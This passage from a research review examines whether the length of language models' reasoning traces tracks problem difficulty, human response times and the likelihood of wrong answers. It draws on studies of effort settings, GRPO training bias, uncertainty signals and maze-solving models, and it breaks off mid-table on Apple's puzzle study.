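In another letter, Yueqing Hu suggested that traces may be performative, meaning that each part of a trace influences what the model writes next, but the trace does not faithfully represent the computation behind the answer. According to Hu and Wang's summary, De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace can account for the effort of human thinking without being faithful. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably isn't in words. If so, the number of tokens could still track the amount of computation, even if the words misdescribe it.

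Carlon and colleagues' experiments show that a trace affects the model's answer. When they replaced a partial trace with an equally long excerpt from another question's trace, accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points for both Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. Random tokens reduced accuracy less, so part of the drop probably came from misleading content. The result does not fully answer Hu, because a trace can affect an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it.

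Dujmović's letter argued that similar behaviour does not show similar mechanisms. Its example was a bird and a car, which both take longer to cover a longer distance, although the bird flaps its wings and the car burns fuel. De Varda and colleagues accepted that they had not shown a shared algorithm. They defended the match at what they call the rational level, which concerns how a system should divide its effort among problems, not the steps it takes to solve them.

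That is a narrower claim than the one in MIT News, where the researchers conclude that reasoning models have a human-like approach to thinking in at least one important way. But it is enough to support using reasoning length as a sign of difficulty, which does not require models to work the way people do.

### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang then tested whether the effort setting affects the match with human response times. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the six tasks at low, medium and high effort, with random sampling turned off. The table shows the results, with the average within-task correlations converted from Hu and Wang's transformed scale.

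| Effort | Average correlation within tasks | Correlation across tasks | Arithmetic contrasts in the human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.52 | 0.893 | 16 of 16 |
| Medium | 0.51 | 0.887 | 16 of 16 |
| High | 0.51 | 0.892 | 15 of 16 |

The paper concludes that training fixes how a model divides its tokens among problems, and that the effort setting only caps how much it writes. However, the setting hardly changed the length of the traces, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low effort. The difference was larger on Logic-ALE and relational reasoning, but still small compared with the differences between tasks.

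Hu and Wang write that unchanged correlations would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length. By that standard, their arithmetic results provide almost no evidence about effort, because trace length changed little. They treat this small change as a finding in its own right, but it could also mean that the models had little to add on short problems.

The statistical evidence for no effect is also weak. Hu and Wang compared each pair of settings using a Bayes factor, which here is the probability of the data if the setting affects the correlation, divided by the probability if it does not. The three factors were 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43. At 0.42, the data are about 2.4 times as likely if the setting has no effect, so someone who began at even odds would end up about 70% confident that it has none. Hu and Wang's threshold for moderate evidence of no effect is a factor below one-third,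 and they call these results inconclusive. Each comparison used only 12 pairs of correlations, from two models on six tasks.

They put more weight on how close the average correlations are at low and high effort, which is a better argument. Their statistics imply that these averages are unlikely to differ by more than about 0.06. But this precision doesn't help much where the traces stayed the same length at both effort levels.

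### Simple sums

The arithmetic contrasts are a more useful test of whether reasoning length increases with difficulty at all. Hu and Wang compared addition with subtraction, sums without carrying with sums that required it, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit ones. They tested two models on each contrast, in digits and in words, which gave 16 comparisons at each of three effort settings. The models wrote more on the version that people found harder in 47 of the 48 comparisons.

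The 48 comparisons are better treated as 16, because the three settings produced arithmetic traces of almost the same length. Even those 16 share many of the same arithmetic problems. Still, results this consistent would be very unlikely if trace length were unrelated to the problems.

Hu and Wang's results seem to conflict with Vankov and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss-120b wrote about as much for one-digit sums as for two-digit ones. But Hu and Wang counted only the direction of each difference, so one extra token counted as much as a hundred. The model may write more for two-digit sums, as Hu and Wang found, but only slightly more, and not as much as Vankov and colleagues expected.

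The most reliable contrast was between problems with two numbers and problems with three, but the harder problems are also longer to copy out. Carrying is a fairer test because 27 + 35, which requires it, has the same number of digits as 21 + 35, which does not. Carrying slowed people significantly when the problems were written in digits but not when they were written in words. For problems in digits, gpt-oss-120b wrote significantly more when the problem required carrying, at all three settings. With both models pooled, however, the difference fell just short of significance (p ≈ 0.08). Carrying is the contrast least affected by wording, so these results support a link between reasoning length and difficulty, but less strongly than the count of 47 suggests. Models trained on mazes allow a more precise test, because researchers can calculate how many steps each maze requires.

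### When a shorter trace only means stopping sooner

Carlon and colleagues' results suggest that, on harder questions, the effort setting does more than cap reasoning length. They tested both gpt-oss models on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They let a model finish a question at low or medium effort, then cut off its high-effort trace for the same question at the same number of tokens. If the setting were only a cap, the high-effort run should usually have finished by that point too, but in many cases it had not.

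The answers from the completed low- and medium-effort traces were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than those from the high-effort traces at the same length. At 512 tokens, most of this advantage came from lower-effort runs having already finished, so it does not necessarily mean that the model reasons better at lower effort. Among runs that were all unfinished, the differences were smaller and went in both directions. High-effort runs could reach higher accuracy when the researchers let them finish.

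Telling Qwen3-14B in the prompt that it had a limited number of tokens and should be concise shortened its traces by 12% to 17%. The size of the stated limit had little effect. On GPQA Diamond, raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median trace only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. At equal token counts, the prompt changed accuracy on these questions by between −0.5 and +1.3 points, so the shorter traces were not consistently better.

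Another instruction asked the model to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer. On MMLU-Pro, this cut the median trace from 1,083 tokens to 679 and raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Much of the gain again came from stopping sooner, as the share of runs that had finished with the right answer by that point rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. Accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs of runs that were both still unfinished, so stopping sooner does not explain the whole gain.

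The median trace was 37% shorter with the instruction, although the questions were equally difficult. If a developer added a similar instruction to a coding agent, users might see shorter traces and wrongly conclude that their bugs had become easier for the agent to fix.

### How training changes the link

Training can also weaken the link between reasoning length and human response time. Developers often make cheaper reasoning models through distillation, which trains a model to imitate the reasoning traces of a more capable one. Hu and Wang cite an earlier study by Hu and others in which the average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for models trained with reinforcement learning and 0.34 for models distilled from them. Reasoning length and response time therefore shared about 41% of their variation in the first group and 12% in the second, although the distilled models still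 wrote long traces.

This result fits poorly with Vankov and colleagues' explanation. If models write more on hard problems because they imitate longer solutions to such problems, distilled models should show the pattern clearly, because they learned to reason by imitation, but they lost much of it. Fan and colleagues found similar evidence when they used 50 examples to pass on DeepSeek-R1's long answers to a student model, which wrote more even on school arithmetic. Imitation seems to transfer the habit of writing at length more easily than the ability to judge when length is needed. However, student models are usually smaller than their teachers, which could explain some of the difference.

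The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of ten reasoning models on 40 tasks in mathematics, science, language and code, each with 30 versions of increasing difficulty. Most of the models reasoned for longer as the difficulty rose, but a distilled model was again the exception. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the ten, reasoned for longer on the easier language problems.

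All ten models failed a stricter test. The researchers combined pairs of mathematics problems into single questions, each of which should take as much effort as its two parts added together. A model that writes 500 tokens on one problem and 800 on another should write about 1,300 on both together. A model's reasoning length can therefore rise with difficulty without consistently measuring the work a problem requires.

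A model can also become more accurate while its reasoning length stays almost constant. In *m2sv*, Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026) gave models a map of a road intersection and a photograph taken there, and asked which way the camera was facing. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can process images, on about 4,400 correct traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

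| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy | Reasoning length as difficulty rises |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.3% | Long, no consistent trend |
| Fine-tuned on traces | 39.8% | Short, nearly constant |
| With reinforcement learning added | 43.9% | Short, nearly constant |

Shin and colleagues measured difficulty by how long people took to respond. Gemini 3 Pro, which was much more accurate, wrote more on the intersections that took people longer. The fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL-8B were more accurate than the original but wrote about the same amount on every intersection.

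The original model's reasoning length did not follow difficulty either, so training did not destroy an existing link. Guessing would have been right about 31% of the time, so even the best version had only a limited grasp of the task. The experiment still shows that a model can get better at a task without learning to write more on harder examples. It is also evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning produces human-like reasoning length, because adding reinforcement learning here left the traces short and nearly constant.

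### What human response time measures

People take longer to solve problems they find difficult, so a model whose reasoning length matches human solving time writes more on those problems. This match supports using reasoning length as a sign of difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the model has understood any particular problem.

Human response time is also an imperfect measure of what is difficult for a model. In the map experiment, it did predict Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy overall, which fell from 82% on the intersections that people answered fastest to 50% on those they answered slowest. But it did not reflect the model's difficulty with highly symmetrical three-way intersections. People took about 15 seconds on three-way intersections regardless of symmetry, while Gemini 3 Pro was right on 73% of those with intermediate symmetry and 59% of the most symmetrical ones.

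Response time also doesn't reliably show whether a person has understood. Shin and colleagues excluded two annotators, one fast and one slow, because their answers disagreed with everyone else's. One of the two scored only 22% and tended to choose the direction opposite to the correct one, having misunderstood what a marker on the map meant. The pattern of wrong answers and a conversation afterwards revealed this mistake, which this report classes as a failure to grasp the request.

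A model that understands a set of problems and one that does not can also show the same correlation across them. If two models both write 200 tokens on every easy problem and 2,000 on every hard one, their token counts correlate equally well with human response times, even if one model solves every problem and the other solves none. The correlation is calculated only from token counts and response times, so it does not reflect whether the answers are right.

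The same applies to the agent repairing the PDF export. If its reasoning length usually follows difficulty, several pages of reasoning suggest that the bug is hard, but not whether the agent has found the cause or is still going through possibilities. To learn that from length, a researcher would have to compare several attempts at the same bug. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reports that human response times and model reasoning lengths show the same correlation with difficulty across problems, even though people and models follow opposite policies on when to stop. This difference appears only when the problem is held fixed.

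## Reasoning length in right and wrong attempts

In a single-author preprint from June 2026, Wang went back to the data behind the match with human response times to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The attempts were made by people and by six open reasoning models on three kinds of task. The main task was a set of 400 ARC grid puzzles, with 4,091 attempts by people and 1,637 by models.

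### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Difficulty is a confound here too, because people take longer on hard puzzles and fail them more often. Item fixed effects remove this confound by giving each puzzle its own baseline duration, so an attempt counts as long or short only relative to other attempts at the same puzzle. If people typically spend two minutes on one puzzle and six on another, a four-minute attempt is long for the first and short for the second.

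In slightly simplified notation, the regression is

log(duration) = α + β₁ × correct + β₂ × correct × model + agent baseline + puzzle baseline + error

Here "correct" is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and "model" is 1 for an attempt by a model and 0 for one by a person. Duration is in seconds for people and in tokens for models. The logarithm turns differences into ratios, so the different units do not matter. β₁ is the gap between right and wrong attempts for people, and β₂ is how much that gap differs for models.

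On the grid puzzles, β₂ was −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. People who solved a puzzle had spent longer on it than people who failed it, while models that solved it had written less than models that failed it. The table adds the results for the other two tasks. The middle columns come from separate regressions for people and models, and a positive number means that right attempts were longer.

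| Task | People | Models | Difference in the joint regression (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | +0.24 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

In the first row, people's right attempts at a grid puzzle lasted about 27% longer than their wrong ones, while models' wrong traces were about 26% longer than their right ones.

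Pooling attempts across puzzles would be misleading for both people and models. For people, right and wrong attempts then take almost the same time, because quick solutions to easy puzzles hide the extra time spent solving hard ones. For models, wrong traces in the pooled data are 2.2 times as long as right ones, but most of that gap probably comes from hard puzzles, which produce both long traces and errors.

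The relational-reasoning result is weak evidence for any contrast between people and models. In the separate regressions, right attempts were longer than wrong ones for both groups. The models' figure changed from +0.31 to −0.50 when Wang fitted the groups together, because the joint regression gives people and models the same baseline for each problem and estimates it mostly from the much larger human sample. If difficulty lengthens models' traces more than people's response times, a shared baseline removes too little of its effect from the models' figure, and the remainder looks like a difference between right and wrong attempts. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task.

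The same problem may inflate the −0.66 for grid puzzles, since the separate regressions imply a difference of about −0.47. But the two methods at least give the same direction for both groups there.

The main limitation is that each model answered each problem once, so the comparison of right and wrong attempts at a problem is between different models. The human comparison is likewise between different people. If DeepSeek-R1 solves a puzzle in 5,000 tokens and another model fails it after 9,000, the second model might have written 9,000 tokens even if it had succeeded. The models also solved only 247 of the 1,637 grid puzzles they attempted, so the figures for right attempts are based on few cases.

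Wang suggests that people and models follow different policies on when to stop. In this account, a solver should continue as long as

expected improvement in the answer from another step > cost of that step

Some people who failed had apparently decided early that more work was not worth it, while others kept trying. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter involved a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter 79. Boredom and lost time do not deter a model. If it has learned in training that another paragraph is usually worthwhile, it will continue even when an attempt is making no progress.

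### Ten attempts by one model

*ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) makes the comparison that Wang's data did not allow. Yi and colleagues gave 150 mathematics problems, 30 from each of five collections, to two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered every problem ten times. Yi and colleagues dropped the problems that a model got right every time or wrong every time, then compared the average lengths of its right and wrong responses to each remaining problem.

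Wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger one. These gaps are large compared with the larger model's average response, which ranged from 5,034 to 11,382 tokens on four of the collections. Neither the difficulty of the problem nor differences between models can explain the result, because both were the same on each side of the comparison.

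Part of the gap may come from responses that hit the token limit before reaching an answer, since these are very long and presumably count as wrong. Yi and colleagues do not say how they treated such cases. They print a trace from the smaller model, which had a limit of 16,000 tokens, that ends up repeating little more than the word "wait". A few traces like that would considerably raise the average length of wrong responses, even if ordinary wrong answers were only slightly longer than right ones.

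Long traces may accompany errors without causing them. Carlon and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B became more accurate the later they interrupted it, so extra reasoning helped on average. A model may write a long trace because an attempt has already gone wrong, and some of those attempts may recover. Wang proposes separating these effects by running the same model on the same problem repeatedly with randomly chosen token limits and measuring how accuracy changes with the limit.

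The main purpose of *ShorterBetter* was to train models to write less. The reward for each response was

reward = α × correct − β × |length − target|

where the target is the length of the shortest right response among several attempts at the problem. For the larger model, α was 2 and β was 0.001. A right response 2,000 tokens over the target therefore earned 2 − 2 = 0, the same as a wrong response of exactly the target length. After this training, the model's responses on four mathematics collections were 62% shorter on average, and its accuracy was 7.1 points higher.

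On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model's average response fell from 11,382 tokens in the old version to 5,288 in the new one. A response of 6,000 tokens would have been short for the old version but slightly long for the new one. Anyone who uses length as a warning sign has to establish the normal length for each version of a model.

### Length as a confidence signal

A user usually has one response to each question and wants to know which responses to distrust. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested whether reasoning length helps identify them. They used six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. The ten datasets included medical exam questions, trivia, science questions and predictions from survey data.

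The measure is AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a longer trace than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For OpenThinker2-32B, the average across the datasets was 0.73, ranging from 0.62 on a set of graduate-level questions to 0.81 on trivia. Length predicted errors about as well as the model's stated confidence did, with average AUROCs within 0.03 of each other.

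The two signals also contain different information. Devic and colleagues put both on a common scale and added them. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the sum beat each signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Length also has the advantage that measuring it requires no change to the prompt.

One test of whether reasoning length was only a stand-in for difficulty used OpenThinker2-32B's answers to 10,000 mathematics questions, which GPT-4o had sorted into difficulty levels. Within each level, length still separated right from wrong answers better than chance. This is a weaker control than repeated attempts at one problem, because questions at the same level can differ a lot, and GPT-4o's ratings may not match how hard the questions are for OpenThinker2. The signal also tended to weaken on the hardest questions, where the model made more errors and a warning would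 be more useful.

### A training method that tolerates long errors

Longer wrong answers could also be a by-product of how developers train reasoning models. A common reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, has the model write several responses to a question and scores each one. It then calculates each response's advantage:

advantage = (response's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

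Training with GRPO makes a response's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long. This discourages long wrong answers less than short ones and, among right answers, favours short ones.

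Zichen Liu and others identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and proposed a version of the method, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each version. The table shows how well length then predicted errors across the ten datasets, and how long the responses were on one of them, TriviaQA.

| Training | AUROC of length | Right answers, mean (median) characters | Wrong answers, mean (median) characters |
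|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.558 | not reported | not reported |
| GRPO | 0.585 | 795 (631) | 2,846 (836) |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.591 | 1,003 (921) | 1,314 (1,093) |

Length predicted errors about equally well after either kind of training, so the bias is not necessary for the signal, though it does seem to affect how much longer wrong answers are. Wrong answers averaged 2,051 characters longer than right ones with GRPO, and 311 characters longer with Dr. GRPO. The median differences were much smaller, at 205 and 172 characters respectively, which suggests that GRPO produced a small number of extremely long wrong answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the lengths, so a few extreme cases barely affect it.

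The experiment does not show how much the bias contributes in fully trained models. Both versions of the training raised the AUROC only slightly, to less than 0.60, well below OpenThinker2's 0.73. Devic and colleagues also point to Skywork-OR1, a larger model whose developers left out the division and whose wrong answers are still clearly longer than its right ones. But Skywork-OR1 started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with GRPO, so the pattern could have come from DeepSeek-R1.

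### Length without reasoning training

Devic and colleagues found that length was almost useless for predicting accuracy in models that had not yet had reasoning training, and concluded that the training changes how length relates to accuracy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, September 2026) casts doubt on how general this is. Althoubi collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from eight models. Four of the models wrote reasoning traces. The other four were two Gemma 3 models, which had no reasoning training, and two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off.

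On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the AUROC of response length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929 across the eight models, with Gemma-3-27B the highest. It averaged 0.872 for the four reasoning models and 0.878 for the other four. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be more informative in the reasoning models, and reports that the prediction failed.

Only the two Gemma models really test whether the signal needs reasoning training, since the Qwen3 models had that training but weren't using it. Wang provides further evidence from DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace. Its outputs on the relational problems were much longer when it was wrong.

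Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the kind of question asked. An ordinary model writes out its working on a mathematics problem, so the length of its response varies with the problem. It may answer a trivia or multiple-choice question in a sentence, however hard the question is, and length is then little help in predicting whether the answer is right. Across the eight models, length's AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on mathematics problems with open-ended answers, and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. On this account, reasoning training made length informative on Devic and colleagues' datasets because it led models to give long responses to questions they used to answer briefly.

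This explanation also limits what the high MATH-500 figures can show. If length varies on MATH-500 because the problems vary in difficulty, an AUROC of 0.9 may mostly reflect the model writing more on hard problems and failing them more often. Althoubi did not compare right and wrong answers to the same problem, but the paper's released records include the length and grade of every answer, so others could make that comparison.

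Length also did worse on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500, by between 0.079 and 0.220 depending on the model. In six of the eight models, no other signal that Althoubi measured lost more, and in the other two, length's loss was within 0.003 of the largest. A company that checked the signal on mathematics could find it much less reliable elsewhere. However, two of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, so some of the loss probably comes from the change of format. The highest AUROC in the study, 0.965, was on another of the four, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers.

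### Longer traces with the same answer

Braun, Loose and colleagues (October 2026) confirmed in *U-Space* that wrong answers are longer in three more recent models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. On four benchmarks, the median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, and length distinguished wrong responses from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.686. They excluded responses that reached the token limit, so truncation cannot explain these results, though it could explain those in *ShorterBetter*.

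They then sorted responses into ten groups by length and repeated the analysis within each group. The AUROC of length fell to 0.524. This was nearly inevitable because responses in the same group hardly differ in length, so it doesn't mean that length carried no information. The grouping is more useful for testing other measures of uncertainty. The AUROC of TokUR, which reruns the model with small random changes to its parameters, fell from 0.696 to about 0.60, so much of its apparent predictive power had come from tracking length.

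Braun and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning trace directly. They put 24 short factual questions to Gemma 4, such as what colour snow is, and recorded its answers with an empty trace. Then they filled the trace with counting ("1, 2, 3"), up to 20,000 tokens, and checked whether the original answer was still the model's most likely reply. No answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, at any length.

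The aim was to test how padding affects other uncertainty scores. Scores that add up doubt over every token rose as the trace grew, and scores that average it moved towards the value for plain counting. A person judging by length would be misled too, since they would think "white" after 20,000 tokens of counting was far more doubtful than "white" after none. No ordinary trace looks like this, but a prompt that asks for a detailed explanation or a second check can also lengthen a trace for reasons unrelated to doubt. Length therefore predicts errors only when traces are long for the usual reasons.

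### Counting "maybe" and "wait"

If length by itself means so little, the real signal may be something that usually comes with it. Devic and colleagues propose "forking tokens", where the model's probabilities are spread over many possible continuations (high entropy), so the text could easily have gone another way. In reasoning models, these tokens include "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". A model that keeps reaching such points writes more of these words and a longer trace.

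For OpenThinker2-32B, the count of the 50 highest-entropy tokens had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. Counting only the best single word gave an average of 0.724, and that word was "maybe" on seven of the ten datasets. The 0.724 figure is somewhat inflated because Devic and colleagues picked the best word for each dataset after seeing the results.

The number of hedging words in a trace correlates strongly with its length (the median correlation is above 0.8), so it is hard to tell which explains the other. Althoubi argues that the count is just a proxy for length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count's AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after a statistical adjustment for length. Braun and colleagues likewise found that the number of different uncertainty words in a trace had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.59 among responses of similar length.

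But on some tasks, the wording of a trace does seem to help indicate whether the answer is right, beyond what its length indicates. Wang found that wrong traces on the grid puzzles contained 0.43 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters than right ones, after adjusting for trace length, puzzle and model. On relational reasoning, wrong traces instead contained more repetition. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), which describes length as inconsistent across models, reports that traces with no hedging led to the right answer 96% of the time across seven models and three benchmarks. Short traces are less likely to contain a hedge, so length may explain some of that figure too.

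### Wrong answers and misunderstanding

If a model's trace is much longer than usual for similar questions under the same settings, its answer is worth checking. Length is mainly useful for deciding which answers to check first. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes among a model's eight answers to the same question by confidence signals, including length. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark significantly beat a simple majority vote, and the weighted and simple votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time.

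A better predictor of errors is not necessarily a better measure of understanding, and multiple choice shows why. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses the rest at random. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, then

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of a set of graduate-level science questions right, with four options each. On these assumptions, it knew only 18% of the answers, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. Now imagine a perfect measure of what the model knows. It would always rank a right answer that the model knew above a wrong one, but it could not tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so it would rank those correctly only half the time. Althoubi shows that its AUROC would be

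K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

which is 0.735 for Gemma-3-12B. A flawless measure of knowledge would therefore look like a mediocre predictor of errors. Knowledge is rarely all or nothing, and models don't guess evenly among the options, but the gap between the two goals remains.

Comparing several attempts at one problem avoids the confound of difficulty, but Yi and colleagues could use only problems that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The model evidently had enough skill to solve those problems sometimes, and its parameters were the same in every attempt. The extra 5,500 tokens therefore distinguish wrong attempts from right ones on problems within the model's ability. They provide little evidence about problems where the model lacks the knowledge altogether, because it gets those wrong every time and the comparison excludes them.

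These studies also provide little evidence about whether a model understood the request, because their benchmarks mostly consist of complete questions with answers graded against a key. The agent that has to fix "export" might immediately and wrongly assume the developer means the spreadsheet export, find a real bug there and fix it in a short trace. The trace's length would not reveal the mistake, because the repair itself went smoothly. If the agent had correctly chosen the PDF export and struggled with an obscure bug, it might have written ten times as much despite understanding the request.

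## Mazes and puzzles of known difficulty

Human response times indirectly measure how hard a problem is for a model. For some puzzles, researchers can calculate the difficulty instead. They can count the steps a search program takes to solve a maze, which is the same number every time, and for several classic puzzles a formula gives the length of the shortest solution. Researchers can then generate any number of problems at each level of difficulty and have a program check every answer.

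Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, used mazes to test whether a model's reasoning gets longer as problems get harder. They trained a small language model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes and nothing else, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. Outside researchers cannot know this about a model like DeepSeek-R1.

### Counting the steps in a maze

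Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells with a start, a goal and some walls. A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. For each cell it reaches, it calculates

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start to that cell, and h is the distance from there to the goal, counted horizontally and vertically as if there were no walls. The algorithm keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest f, adds that cell's free neighbours to the list, and closes the cell so that it never explores it again. It stops when it closes the goal.

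Palod and colleagues recorded this process as a text trace, with a "create" entry whenever A* adds a cell to the list and a "close" entry whenever it closes one. A maze's difficulty is the total number of entries in its trace. In one of their examples, the goal is four moves from the start on an empty grid, and the trace has 17 create entries and 8 close entries, for a difficulty of 25. The model learned to read a maze, write a trace and then give the path.

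All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which generates mazes without loops. On 1,000 new mazes of the same type, the model found a valid path 80% of the time. Palod and colleagues also gave it 100 grids with no obstacles between the start and the goal, and it found a valid path in only five. On some of the grids, it kept generating text until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by an overlapping team, gives the correlations between the length of the model's traces and the length of A*'s. Searchformer-style mazes, named after an earlier project, have walls scattered at random over 30% to 50% of the grid, so they can contain loops. The last row also includes three other types of maze.

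| Mazes in the test | Solved | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (same type as in training) | 79.9% | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All five types together | 43.4% | 0.01 | 0.41 |

Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a few extreme values can change it a lot. Spearman's ρ uses only the order of the values. On the familiar mazes, ranking the model's traces by length gave almost exactly the same order as ranking the mazes by difficulty (ρ = 0.98), and the much lower r probably reflects a few traces that were far too long. On the Searchformer-style mazes, neither measure shows any relation.

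Palod and colleagues conclude that the commonly assumed link between trace length and difficulty is misleading, and that length depends on how far a problem is from the training data. Valmeekam and colleagues call length "largely agnostic" to difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with a ρ of 0.98 on the mazes the model could solve.

### How far the maze results go

A* can need many operations to cross an empty grid, even though a person would find the task trivial and walk straight to the goal. In the four-move example, the start and goal are opposite corners of a block of eight cells. Every cell in the block lies on some shortest path, so all eight have the same f and A* closes them all. A corridor of the same length with no side branches would need 9 entries instead of 25. The test grids had an open area of 22 by 22 cells, and a path between its opposite corners would need 967 entries.

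Some of the empty grids were therefore harder than they look, by the study's own measure. But at about five tokens each, even 967 entries take fewer than 5,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token trace is far longer than any of these grids requires.

A more serious problem is that almost all of these answers were wrong. The model failed on 95 of the 100 empty grids and on every Searchformer-style maze. The results show that length is a poor measure of difficulty when the model fails, but not whether length tracks difficulty when it solves an unfamiliar maze. The same model could be used to test this, because it solved 83% of mazes generated by Kruskal's algorithm and 54% of mazes generated by a depth-first method, and it had trained on neither. Valmeekam and colleagues do not give separate correlations for those two types.

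They trained a second model on Searchformer-style mazes, and it solved between 20% and 62% of the mazes of each type. Across all types, its trace length correlated with difficulty at r = 0.20 and ρ = 0.51. A model that often solves unfamiliar mazes can therefore still have a fairly weak link between trace length and difficulty, although these correlations again include both right and wrong answers.

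The model's training also limits how far the results apply to commercial reasoning models. It learned to copy A* traces, so its ρ of 0.98 on familiar mazes mainly shows that it copied them well. Developers of models like DeepSeek-R1 use reinforcement learning that rewards right answers, with no target trace to copy. Distilled models, which also learn by imitation, had a weaker correlation with human response times than the models they learned from, so a model trained only to imitate may be an unusually bad case.

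Valmeekam and colleagues further trained both of their models with reinforcement learning. In the model trained on Searchformer-style mazes, accuracy on those mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid A* trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. They report no trace lengths after this training, so it is unknown whether trace length followed maze difficulty more or less closely than before.

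Another of their experiments suggests that a model can solve mazes without the link. They shuffled the training data so that each maze came with the A* trace of a different maze, which meant that a trace's length had nothing to do with the maze it was paired with. A model trained on Wilson mazes with shuffled traces solved 83.3% of new ones, compared with 79.9% for a model trained with the right traces and 10.0% for a model trained on paths alone. Writing a trace clearly helped, but the trace did not have to describe the maze, and its length presumably did not depend on the maze's difficulty.

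### Familiarity with the training data

Familiarity can confound any comparison of output length with problem difficulty. Hard problems are often rarer than easy ones in training data. A model that wrote more on problems unlike its training data would therefore tend to write more on hard problems, even if difficulty itself had no effect. If it also failed more often on unfamiliar problems, length would predict errors as well.

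Palod and colleagues believe that something like this explains the link in large models, but their experiments do not establish it because they never measured how far each maze was from the training data. They found that trace length stops following difficulty on unfamiliar mazes, but not that it rises with unfamiliarity. Separating the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity would require problems that are hard but familiar and problems that are easy but unfamiliar. If unfamiliarity drives length, traces should be long on the easy, unfamiliar problems and short on the hard, familiar ones.

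A test that uses one type of maze at different lengths comes closer to this. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model only on Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on easier and harder ones.

| Length of the A* trace, in tokens | Solved | Valid traces among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 (easier than in training) | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (same as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
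| 3,500–4,000 (harder) | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 (harder still) | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The easier mazes were just as unfamiliar in length as the harder ones, but the model did slightly better on them than on mazes in the familiar range. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the errors. The drop just above 3,500 tokens is steep, though, so the edge of the training range seems to matter as well as difficulty. The paper does not report the model's own trace lengths on these four groups, which would have been a good test of the familiarity explanation.

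### Puzzles that outgrow the model

The training data of commercial reasoning models is unknown, but researchers can still give these models puzzles with a known number of steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple used four puzzles whose size is set by a single number, N. The last column gives the approximate point at which accuracy had fallen to near zero.

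| Puzzle | What the solver has to do | Fewest moves | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
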